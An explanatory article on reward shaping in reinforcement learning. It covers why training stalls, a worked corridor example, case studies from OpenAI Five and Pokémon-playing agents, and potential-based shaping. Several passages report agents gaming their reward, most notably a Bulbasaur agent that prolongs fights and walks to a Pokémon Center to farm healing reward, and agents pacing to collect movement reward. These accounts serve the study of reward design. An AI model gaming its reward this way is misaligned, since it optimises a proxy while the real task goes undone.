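# Human-Readable Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning: Escaping Local Optima and the Role of Human Priors

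## What is reward shaping, and what does it mean for learning to get stuck?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the ones that come with the task. People do this when a program fails to learn from the task's own reward or would take impractically long. For example, a chess program that receives a point only for winning might also receive a small fraction of a point for each piece it captures. Whoever adds that fraction gives the program some knowledge about chess (captures tend to help) that it would otherwise have to discover through play.

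Whether the extra reward helps depends a good deal on why learning stalled. Stalls with different causes can look alike on a chart of progress, so this section explains how learning works before explaining how it stops.

### The learning loop

Murphy (2025) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field. At each step, a learner observes the state of its environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward. The learner chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the system learns by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called its parameters, θ.

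The learner maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, or one attempt at the task). Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A shorter route to the same reward therefore gives a higher return. At γ = 0, the learner considers only the next reward.

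A value function, V(s) = E[G | s], gives the average return a learner would get by starting from state s and following a particular policy. Suppose three cells lie in a row between two end points, and only one end point gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, the cell beside the goal has value 1, the next has 0.9 and the farthest has 0.81, so a learner that knew these values could reach the goal by moving towards higher ones. With γ = 1, every cell has value 1, so the learner couldn't use the values to choose a direction. In practice, a learner has to estimate the values from experience, and if no episode has yet reached the goal, every estimate is zero.

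Many methods adjust the policy directly. Write J(θ) for the average return of the policy with parameters θ. A policy gradient method repeats the update

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

where the gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the average return fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The learner cannot compute this gradient exactly and has to estimate it from sampled episodes. REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, in effect makes actions more probable when high returns followed them. Its estimates are noisy, and "actor-critic" methods reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy and comparing each outcome with it.

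All of these methods make small changes that improve the return near the current policy, and their updates don't compare that policy with very different ones. *Curious Explorer* (2021), a theoretical paper on exploration, states that the function being maximized can have several peaks, so the general guarantees cover only reaching a local optimum. Even those guarantees assume exact gradients, or at least estimates that are right on average.

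### What a shaping term adds

In its simplest form reward shaping changes one line of the program:

training reward = task reward + F

The shaping term, F, can depend on the state, the action, or the move from one state to the next, and it can be negative. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem. These rewards are often sparse, meaning they are zero at almost every step. Shaping makes the reward denser, so the learner gets some feedback on partial progress.

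Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe F as a vehicle for "our prior beliefs of the final policy". Those beliefs can be wrong. Once F is part of the training reward, the learner maximises the sum of the task reward and F, and the policy that does best on the sum may not do best on the task. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of F, avoids this problem. With other forms of F, it matters to keep the task metric, which measures what the designer actually wants, separate from the training reward, because the training reward may rise only because the learner is collecting more reward from F.

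A shaping term is human-readable if it depends on quantities that a person can name and check, so that someone with a log of the episode could recompute it by hand. One example is a tenth of a point for each room entered for the first time. MineCLIP, a reward for programs that play the video game Minecraft, is not human-readable. Murphy describes it as using a neural network, trained on a large collection of videos and accompanying text, to compare the most recent frames of the game with a written goal, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. A person can state the purpose of that reward in one sentence, but can't use the sentence to work out what score the network will give a particular stretch of video. If the score is odd, they can't trace it to a specific line in a rule.

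A designer may understand every word of a readable reward term and still fail to foresee which behaviour it will reward most. Many readable terms turn into wrong objectives this way. Readability does make it fairly easy to trace a strange behaviour back to the clause that rewarded it.

### From animal training to robots

The term "shaping" comes from psychology. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 article for *Scientific American*, B. F. Skinner wrote that reinforcement lets a trainer shape an animal's behaviour much as a sculptor shapes clay. *The World's First Look at Shaping*, by Peterson, identifies this as the term's first appearance in print. Skinner had already used the method in 1943, when he and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, trained a pigeon to bowl. They rewarded it by hand as it came closer to swiping a small wooden ball down a miniature alley.

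The article gives the procedure in enough detail to follow at home. The aim is to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer first teaches the dog that a click means food, because food itself arrives too slowly: a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect. If the dog just sits there, the trainer clicks for any movement at all. Next only a turn towards the cupboard earns a click, then only a step nearer, then only a movement that brings the nose closer to the handle. A trainer who demands too much too soon may lose what the dog has already learned, and should then go back a stage. Skinner put the whole exercise at about five minutes, even for a beginner. (According to Peterson, he had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote that. A sceptical magazine put him to the test the following year, and he had a Dalmatian running up a wall within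 twenty minutes.)

Skinner also described unintentional shaping. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only when the child raises its voice, so she rewards the loudness she dislikes. As she gets used to the louder voice, the child has to be louder still to get a response.

Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots, and got their best results when both the structure of the program and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behaviour. They borrowed the term "shaping" and the vocabulary of reinforcement from Skinner, as Shalizi notes in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their later book on this work. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, followed the animal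 trainer's method most closely. Their mobile robot began with built-in sequences of actions, and well-timed reinforcement gradually modified these so that it could perform several distinct tasks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used the same psychological ideas to train a learner that had to keep a bicycle upright while steering it to a goal.

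A dog trainer keeps raising the standard and stops rewarding yesterday's progress, whereas a typical shaping term in a program is a fixed formula that gives the same reward for the same event throughout training. In 2002, Laud and DeJong called this fixed kind static and argued that some prior knowledge does not fit into it. Their alternative, dynamic shaping, derived the shaping function from the learner's first experiences. They compared it with static shaping and with no shaping on a simulated two-legged walker, varying how accurate the prior knowledge was. They concluded that dynamic shaping can greatly improve learning "in the appropriate context", a qualification that applies to most results on shaping.

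### Three ways for learning to stall

When engineers say training is "stuck", they usually mean that the return has stopped rising well below the maximum the task allows. At least three conditions can cause this.

On a plateau, small changes to the policy barely change the return, so the gradient is close to zero and gives the learner little direction. The usual cause is sparse rewards. If success takes a long run of correct actions, an untrained policy almost never succeeds, and neither do slight variations of it. But a plateau can occur even with a single decision. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) constructs a case in which the learner works from logged data and only one of K available actions has any estimated reward. The policy is a softmax, so each action has a score and is chosen with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Gradient ascent on this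 problem can remain at least 0.9 below the best achievable value of 1 for a number of updates that grows in proportion to K. This happens because the gradient on an action's score shrinks with the action's probability, so the score of the one good action changes very slowly at first. The learner does eventually leave the plateau, but with a very large number of actions, this may take more updates than any training budget allows.

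A local optimum is a policy that every small change makes worse, although a quite different policy would do better. The gradient near it is informative but leads back to it, so more training does not help. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) demonstrates this in a chain of states, a standard test problem, when episodes do not begin from a wide enough spread of states. The policy that never makes one of the two available moves is then a bad local optimum. The paper also notes that earlier work on such chains had mostly shown plateaus, where bad policies have tiny but nonzero gradients, and had not clearly shown true local optima. The same kind of environment can contain both. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* proves that the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with one situation and no randomness in the rewards.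 These are worst cases built for a proof, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Exploration has collapsed when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. A handful of different choices might reveal better behaviour, but the learner no longer makes those choices, so its data don't show what they would earn. The problem is then in the sample of episodes, whatever the true return looks like.

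The nearest experimental parallel is probably *Zero Collapse* (2026), which trained policy gradient methods in a simulated auction where the reward jumps abruptly as the learner's behaviour changes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved substantially, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. At 10⁻⁷ the drop came much earlier. At 10⁻⁹ no run collapsed within 500 rounds of training, but learning was so slow that the paper does not treat those runs as evidence of stability. It also distinguishes these failures from runs that never found informative rewards, which matters when choosing a remedy. One would have to examine the actions to tell whether exploration had narrowed, because the reward curve alone cannot establish this. A large update could equally have moved the policy onto a plateau, where all nearby bids earn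 nothing.

| Condition | Return during training | Effect of a small change to the policy | Actions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Flat, often from the start and near the level of random behaviour | Almost none | Usually still varied |
| Local optimum | Rises, then settles below what is possible | Return goes down | Often orderly, and competent at the wrong thing |
| Collapsed exploration | Settles or falls after some learning | Hard to estimate, because alternatives rarely occur | A few actions account for nearly everything |

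Repeating the run from different random starting points also helps distinguish plateaus from local optima. Runs on a common plateau tend to stay at the same low level, while runs caught in local optima may settle at several different levels. The conditions also overlap, as a very small example shows.

### A corridor with two exits

The corridor is an invented example, and its figures come from direct calculation, not an experiment. A walker starts at cell 0. The exit at cell −1, one step to the left, gives a reward of 0.5, and the exit at cell +3, three steps to the right, gives a reward of 1. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, and there is no discount. The policy has a single adjustable number, the probability p of stepping right, which is the same in every cell.

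The chance of leaving by the better exit is

P = p³ / (p² + (1−p)²)

and the expected number of steps is

T = (1−4P) / (1−2p), which equals 3 at p = 0.5.

The walker always receives 0.5, receives another 0.5 if it reaches +3, and loses 0.1 per step, so its average return is J = 0.5 + 0.5P − 0.1T.

| p | P | T | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.24 | 0.376 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 2.03 | 0.320 |
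| 0.4 | 0.123 | 2.54 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 | 0.591 | 3.41 | 0.454 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |

Always stepping right gives the highest return, 0.7. But the return falls from 0.4 at p = 0 to a low of about 0.308 near p = 0.4 before rising. Gradient ascent in small steps from p = 0.3 therefore lowers p and ends at the worse exit, with a return of 0.4. Starting from p = 0.5, the same method reaches a return of 0.7.

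The walker gets stuck near p = 0 because raising p slightly leads to many abandoned trips and almost no completed ones. Stepping right once and then returning to the start adds two steps, which lowers the total reward by 0.2, while the chance of completing the trip to +3 grows only with the cube of p. Allowing a separate probability in each cell would not remove the trap, since a small change at cell 0 alone still adds only the detour.

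The learner gets stuck even though, at least at first, it sometimes reaches the better exit. At p = 0.3 the walker reaches +3 in roughly one episode out of 21, so a batch of 50 episodes would contain at least one such success about nine times in ten. But the losses from failed episodes outweigh these successes, so a larger batch would only move the learner in the wrong direction more reliably.

Later in training, the walker rarely reaches +3. It does so once in 820 episodes at p = 0.1 and about once in a million at p = 0.01. By then the local optimum has also made exploration collapse. The same corridor can produce a plateau if the near exit gives no reward and steps carry no penalty. The return is then P, which rises with a slope of about 0.0003 at p = 0.01. The gradient now points the right way, but it is so small that sampling noise would hide it.

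Increasing the reward at the real goal does little in the original corridor once the walker has settled. At p = 0.01, the walker reaches +3 once in a million episodes, so raising the reward there from 1 to 100 hardly affects the average, and the gradient still points left. The walker still steps onto cell 1 in one episode out of a hundred, so a reward there would have a noticeable effect.

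## How does a simple reward term get stalled learning moving again?

The corridor walker settled at the near exit because almost every trip that began to the right brought more penalty than reward. The designer can add a bonus of 0.4 the first time the walker steps onto cell 1 in each episode. The walker reaches that cell with probability p, so the bonus adds 0.4p to the average return. This removes the dip, so the return rises throughout, from 0.4 at p = 0 to 1.1 at p = 1, and small uphill steps lead to the better exit from any starting value of p.

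The bonus has to exceed roughly 0.3, because the original return falls by about 0.3 per unit of p at its steepest, near p = 0.18. A bonus of 0.25 makes the first small move to the right worthwhile, but the return then peaks again near p = 0.065, where gradient ascent stops. The timing of the bonus also matters. If every visit to cell 1 earned 0.4, a walker that could choose separately in each cell could step back and forth between cells 0 and 1, gain 0.2 on each round trip, and never leave.

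In the corridor, a calculation shows why the walker stopped improving. In a larger task, the designer usually has to find out by watching.

### Watch, diagnose, write, retrain

The designer usually watches some episodes, states in a sentence why the learner has stopped improving, adds a reward term that addresses that reason, and trains again. The new term may cause another stall, in which case the designer repeats these steps.

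*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight along three paths, called lanes, and try to destroy each other's base. At one stage of training, the researchers noticed that all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came along it. They thought this was a local optimum because grouping earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. So during training they assigned each hero at random to some of the lanes and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent outside them.

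The team later compared training with and without the lane assignments and found little benefit, so the penalty may not have been necessary. Without such a comparison, a designer who sees a bad habit disappear can't tell whether more training alone would have removed it.

Sometimes learning stalls because of something other than the reward. The Dota 2 heroes also learned early on never to approach Roshan, a powerful creature that always defeated them, and they kept avoiding it even once they were strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues randomized Roshan's health between zero and full during training, so that some early attacks succeeded. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found their Pokémon-playing agent spinning on the spot. In that game, the first press of a direction button turns the character and the second moves it, but their program sent only one press per action, so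 they changed it to send two.

When changing the reward is the right fix, most readable terms are of four kinds. Progress terms give small rewards as the learner gets closer to the goal or covers new ground. Subgoal terms give a single reward when the learner completes a recognisable step. The other two kinds address the trap directly, either by penalising the behaviour in which the learner is stuck or by rewarding it for ending up far from the place where it gets stuck.

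### Paying for progress

Distance is the simplest measure of progress. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a learner moves a cart to bring a hinged pole to a target angle, and the shaping term depends on how far the pole is from that angle. With the term, the learner found good policies by episode 70. Without it, learning was much slower on average, and one run plateaued and never reached the goal state in 300 episodes.

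To write a distance term, someone must know where the goal is and how to measure the distance to it. In a large world, a cruder option is to reward the learner for covering new ground. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such a term does and how it interacts with other reward terms.

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks between towns, catches creatures, and trains them for battles. The study covers roughly the first fifth of the game, in which the player has to beat the "gym leader" Brock, cross a maze-like cave, Mt. Moon, and complete several tasks in Cerulean City, including beating a second leader, Misty. At each step the agent receives the screen, a map of nearby coordinates it has already visited, and a few facts about the game's state, then presses one of seven buttons. An episode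 starts with a budget of 10,240 steps and gains 2,048 more for every event the agent completes.

The training reward is the sum of four terms:

- **Events:** 2 for each important trainer battle or step in the story.
- **Navigation:** 0.005 for each coordinate visited for the first time in the episode.
- **Healing:** 2.5 × Σ(health gained / maximum health), summed over a party of up to six creatures.
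- **Levels:** 0.5 × min(L, (L − 22)/4 + 22), where L is the sum of the party's levels. Each level counts for 0.5 up to a total of 22, which the authors considered reasonable for facing Misty, and for 0.125 after that.

The weights set the relative value of quite different activities. An event is worth as much as 400 new coordinates. Restoring one creature from no health to full health is worth 2.5, more than an event.

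Pleines and colleagues removed or rescaled individual reward terms, trained each version of the agent five times with different random seeds, and compared the results with 30 playthroughs by skilled people. The main versions start with a creature called Squirtle, but those in two rows below start with Bulbasaur. The figures are averages at each version's best evaluation point.

| Version | Beats Brock | Reaches Cerulean City | Beats Misty | Coordinates visited | Heals |
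|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 | 13 |
| No navigation term | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| Navigation term × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 | 0 |
| No healing term | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 | 1 |
| No level term | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 | 12 |
| Bulbasaur, all four terms | 95% | 0% | 0% | 2,283 | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing term | 97% | 26% | 0% | 4,787 | 9 |
| Skilled people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,997 | 23 |

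Without the navigation term, the agent stayed close to where it began and reached none of the milestones. The other three terms were still in place, but the agent almost never got far enough for them to matter. Half a hundredth of a point for each new coordinate gave it a difference to learn from within the first few moves. (Counting coordinates also avoids the problem of an earlier Pokémon agent, which earned reward for new screen images and stood watching animated flowers.)

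At ten times the weight, the agent did almost nothing but explore, avoiding even battles and menus because they used up steps. Its average of 3,284 coordinates earned it about 164 points, as much as 82 events would have. Yet it covered less ground than the agent with the smaller weight, probably because the way forward lies beyond Brock and because completed events lengthen the episode. The study tested only three weights for this term (0, 0.005 and 0.05), so it does not show how wide the workable range is. Covering new ground was only a means of getting the agent to the next event, and the skilled players finished everything while visiting fewer than half as many coordinates as the standard agent.

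Bulbasaur's failure came from the healing term. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed drains an opponent's health and restores its own, and the Zubats, wild creatures in Mt. Moon, have a similar move. A fight between the two can go on almost indefinitely, and the agent earns healing reward throughout. The agent learned to stay in these fights and then, just before Bulbasaur fainted, to walk to a Pokémon Center for one more heal. It averaged 399 heals per episode and never reached Cerulean City. In three other versions of the experiment, the agent learned a related habit in at least one run in five. It fought wild creatures near the starting town and then had the character's mother heal the party.

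Removing the healing term helped agents with two of the three starters but hurt those with the third. Bulbasaur agents did then reach Cerulean City, in 26% of episodes, and Charmander agents got there in 88% instead of 53%. But the Squirtle agent beat Misty less often and almost entirely stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. When a whole party faints, the character returns to the last Center it visited, or to its home town if it has visited none, so this agent had to walk much of the route again after each defeat. With the healing term, it had learned to keep a nearby place to restart from, even though the term's formula doesn't include restart locations.

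The level term seems to have been unnecessary. Without it, the agent completed an average of 4.6 of the seven milestones, against 4.2 with it, and its strongest creature reached almost the same level. Pleines and colleagues suggest that rewarding events was enough, since most events are battles that raise levels anyway. However, this difference is well within the spread between runs. With five seeds, the study provides much stronger evidence for large effects, such as those of the navigation term, than for small ones like this.

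Another experiment shows that a reward's timing can matter more than its size. When the agent could choose its starter, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Choosing any starter brings event and level rewards immediately, and Charmander is one or two moves closer than the others. Brock is more than 3,000 steps away. With the study's discount of 0.997 per step, a reward at that distance counts for roughly a ten-thousandth of its value, so saving one move outweighs an easier battle later.

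### Paying for subgoals

The event term in Pokémon Red rewards the agent for completing subgoals. A reward given all at once like this marks where one part of the task ends and the next begins, which a measure of progress may fail to do.

*FlowDPG* (2026) separates the two effects in a real-world robot task where a gripper must open a small case, handle a pod, close the case, and put it in place. The reward had a term for progress within each stage and a bonus for moving to the next stage. Without the progress term, the robot's coverage of the stages fell gradually along the sequence to 80%. Without the stage bonus, it ended at 76%, because hovering near the end of a stage earned almost as much as finishing it. With neither, it ended at 60%, below the starting policy's coverage, and the robot often skipped the middle of the task and put the case straight down. A gripper holding a closed case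 looks much the same before and after the pod-handling, and a reward that comes only at the end does not distinguish the two.

Stage bonuses have to be in proportion to one another. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) tested this on a four-stage robot task. In one version, the earlier stages kept giving large rewards, and the policy stayed at the third stage for about 3,000 training iterations because the reward for starting the fourth was comparatively small. Another version cut a stage's reward to its minimum once the robot had completed it. That policy never got past the first stage, because finishing it meant giving up a reliable reward for a stage that did not yet yield any. Both versions recreated the corridor's dip. The paper's own method, which adjusts the stage rewards during training, avoided both stalls.

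A subgoal bonus is usually safer if the learner can collect it only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus avoids this, but it can still change which route the learner prefers.

More frequent reward is not always better. *AtomicRL* (2026) compared dense rewards for continuous progress with sparser rewards for completed subtasks on a benchmark of long robot tasks, and the subtask rewards gave better results with one of the two training algorithms. The paper's explanation is that dense rewards help while success is rare but later draw the policy towards local gains. Its training schedule therefore steadily reduces (anneals) the dense term.

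Subgoal rewards also cover only the events the designer lists, at the values the designer assigns. Every event in the Pokémon study is worth 2, so a hard battle with Misty earned no more than an easier event, and agents often skipped her. Later, a tree blocks the way to the third gym. To get past it, the player must find a creature that can learn the move Cut, obtain the item that teaches it, go through the menus, and use the move while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this, and no version of the agent managed it. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need another reward term, and they expect additional terms to create more loopholes.

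### Dota 2 with and without the extra terms

OpenAI Five's reward combined 21 weighted terms, most of them for progress or subgoals. Each hero received 5 for a win, lost 1 when it died, gained 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience, and shared in rewards for damaging and destroying buildings. Team members who knew the game designed this reward at the start of the project, and Berner and colleagues report that it worked fairly well with only minor changes.

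Several parts of the reward correct for side effects of others. Killing an enemy hero carries a reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings a large amount of gold and experience, and the penalty offsets part of that reward. Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so late events would have dominated training. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that anything good for one side counted against the other.

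The team found that an agent could learn from a single reward for winning or losing, even though a game lasts about 20,000 steps. In a small-scale run, this agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, far above a hand-written program's 100. A random player scores 0 on this scale, and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. The win/loss agent needed many more samples than the agent with the shaped reward. It seemed to play the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

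So at this level the extra terms mainly saved training time. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the win/loss run also considered rewards up to an hour ahead, while the shaped run looked only three minutes ahead. The comparison also ended well below OpenAI Five's final rating, which was above 250. Berner and colleagues describe the additional signals as important for successful training, but the experiment doesn't show whether win/loss reward alone could have produced a champion at an affordable cost.

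### Penalising the trap

The agent in *PokeRL* had three short tasks at the beginning of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass outside town, and winning the first battle. In early tests, it often paced between two tiles or pressed the same button again and again. (Mudireddy and Patibandla say that the 2025 study used a reward with more than 25 components, but that study's own description gives the four above.)

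They responded with a set of small penalties. The agent receives a small penalty after its third visit to a tile in an episode and a larger one after its fifth. Other penalties apply when it repeats a pattern within its last 20 actions or returns near a recent position. Pressing the same button repeatedly incurs a penalty of 0.1 after three presses and a further 0.2 beyond five. Penalties ten times larger had made training collapse because they swamped the positive rewards.

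They then counted "loop episodes" in samples of 1,000 episodes before and after adding the anti-loop penalties, and the share fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or if the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. The penalties target nearly the same quantities, so the drop shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalized behavior, but not that it got better at the game. With the full system, the agent left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60%, and won roughly half its battles, but the paper gives no success rates for training without the penalties.

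The loops also seem to have come partly from another shaping term. Pacing between two tiles earned small rewards for movement, and the published reward still gives 0.2 per unit of distance moved, whether or not the tile is new. Rewarding only moves to new tiles would have removed that incentive without a loop detector. A penalty on repeat visits also causes problems in a longer game, where a player may have good reason to return to a Pokémon Center many times.

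### Pushing away from the trap

To penalise looping, the designer must first recognise the loop. A more general option, for a learner that has to reach a place, is to reward it for ending far from wherever it tends to get stuck. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) begins with a distance reward that causes a learner to get stuck. The learner receives 1 for reaching the goal g and otherwise −d(s, g), where d(s, g) is the distance from the episode's final state s to the goal. In a U-shaped maze, the wall nearest the goal becomes a local optimum, because the way round it first leads further from the goal.

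If the designer knows where the trap is, they can name that place as an "anti-goal", a, and change the reward for unsuccessful episodes to

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, a)]

The reward now increases with distance from the anti-goal, a state the learner should avoid, and decreases with distance from the goal. The reward for a failure is capped at zero, so it is always lower than the reward of 1 for success. On a simple curved track, this change was enough for the learner to find the goal quickly.

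Trott and colleagues warn, however, that a fixed anti-goal may create a new local optimum. For example, a second dead end that is closer to the goal than to the anti-goal scores 0, the most any failed episode can earn, so a learner that ends up there cannot improve its reward without reaching the goal. The right anti-goal also depends on the maze, the goal and the learning algorithm, so someone would have to choose it again whenever one of these changed.

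Their method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates the trap's location from the learner's own behaviour and keeps updating the estimate:

1. Run the current policy twice from the same starting state with the same goal. Chance makes the two attempts differ.
2. See which attempt ended closer to the goal. Training on distance alone would make this attempt more likely, so if it failed, its end point is a good guess at where the policy is getting stuck.
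3. Recalculate both rewards with the formula above, using each attempt's end point as the other's anti-goal.
4. Always learn from the attempt that ended further away. Learn from the closer one only if it reached the goal, or if the two end points lie within a chosen distance, ε, of each other.
5. Update the policy and repeat.

Suppose one attempt ends against a wall, 2 units from the goal, and the other ends 5 units from the goal. Plain distance reward gives them −2 and −5, which pulls the policy towards the wall. After the recalculation, the second attempt scores −2 if it ended 3 units from the first, and 0 if it ended 5 or more units away. The policy therefore learns to favour attempts that avoid the wall over others that end equally far from the goal. If it then starts to get stuck somewhere else, the anti-goal moves there. Once both attempts regularly reach the goal, only the original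 reward for success remains.

In a two-dimensional maze, an agent trained with the plain distance reward did not reach the goal in any of five runs, because it always ended up in the same misleading corridor. With Sibling Rivalry, the agent reached the goal in all five. Two standard methods for learning without a distance reward each succeeded in one run of five. One is based on curiosity, and the other learns from failed attempts by treating their end points as the goal.

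Agents also got stuck for reasons unrelated to walls, which a person would not have found by looking for dead ends on a map. In one task, the agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to match a picture. Every correct switch brought it closer to the goal, so it didn't need to take a detour. But early in training it switched pixels more or less at random, which usually made the match worse, and it soon learned not to switch any. Similarly, an agent in a Minecraft building task stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks.

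With this method, the designer no longer has to locate the trap but must still supply a useful distance measure. The method also needs complete episodes and control over how they start. The designer must also choose ε, which sets how readily the learner ignores its more promising attempts. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the way to the goal looks worse than the trap, success depended on choosing ε carefully.

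In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) automate more of the reward shaping. Their system, ROSA, trains two learners together. The Controller does the task, while the Shaper decides in which states to add reward and how much. The Shaper receives the same reward as the Controller, plus a bonus when the Controller visits unfamiliar states. It also receives a fixed penalty each time it switches its extra reward on, which discourages it from adding reward everywhere.

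One test used a maze with the same two payoffs as the corridor, 0.5 for an easily reached goal and 1 for a harder one. At first the Controller increasingly went to the easy goal. Later in training it went there less and reached the better goal more often, and a heat map showed that the Shaper had placed its rewards along the path to the better goal. A person would write roughly the same solution for the corridor, rewarding the first steps in the unprofitable direction. The Shaper did this without anyone diagnosing the stall, but there is no written rule to inspect, so a heat map is about the closest one gets to reading the term. The switching cost also needed tuning for each environment, and in a simple grid world ROSA worked well only with costs between about 0.01 and 0.1.

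## Can shaping remove a local optimum without changing the goal?

The bonus that got the corridor walker moving again also changed what the walker was maximising, but this did no harm because the far exit remained the best choice. In Pokémon Red, the healing term led the Bulbasaur agent to learn to prolong fights instead of crossing Mt. Moon. A designer would like a term that guides learning but can never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found such a form, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Its rewards cancel out over a whole episode, which keeps the goal unchanged but also leaves every local optimum in place.

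### Paying for changes in a score

The designer first gives each state s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping term pays the discounted change in that score when the learner moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a state with higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back takes it away. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly mistaken one. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes how Ng and colleagues chose a potential for a grid where a move succeeds about four times in five. They estimated the number of steps still needed by dividing each cell's distance from the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

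To see why the best policy survives, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. An episode of any length T works the same way and leaves

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is just −Φ(first state). The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so nothing it does can affect this amount. Writing J for a policy's average return on the task and J′ for its average return with shaping,

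J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] for every policy π.

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's expected return, so the best policy is still the best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the whole ranking of policies stays the same. The gaps between policies don't change either, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is equally close to optimal after it.

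The corridor is a numerical example of the cancellation. As before, all the corridor figures in this section are direct calculations. The corridor has no discount, so F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the designer gives cells 0, 1 and 2 the potentials 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and gives both exits 0.

| Trip | Shaping reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight out by the near exit | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| One step right, back again, out by the near exit | +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3 |
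| Straight to the far exit | +0.3, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.3 |

The walker earns 0.6 on its way to the far exit and then loses 0.9 on the last step.

### The conditions, and the sense in which the form is necessary

It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If the near exit had a potential of 0.4 and the far exit a potential of 0, shaping would favor the near exit by 0.4. The far exit was originally better by only 0.3, so the near exit would become the better choice.

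A time limit causes a milder problem, because an episode that runs out of time stops in an ordinary state whose potential isn't zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used a limit of 324 steps and a discount of 0.99 in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, so the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. They also point out that the cancellation holds along every path, so it covers learners that see only part of their surroundings.

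*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that never-ending tasks need a discount below 1 and a bounded potential, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero. Without a discount, every policy must be certain to reach an end state eventually. The designer may change the potential during training, as long as the reward for each move uses the new version for the state entered and the old version for the state left.

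According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method". The 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues added a partial converse. For any term that doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy best, though it doesn't necessarily do so in every task.

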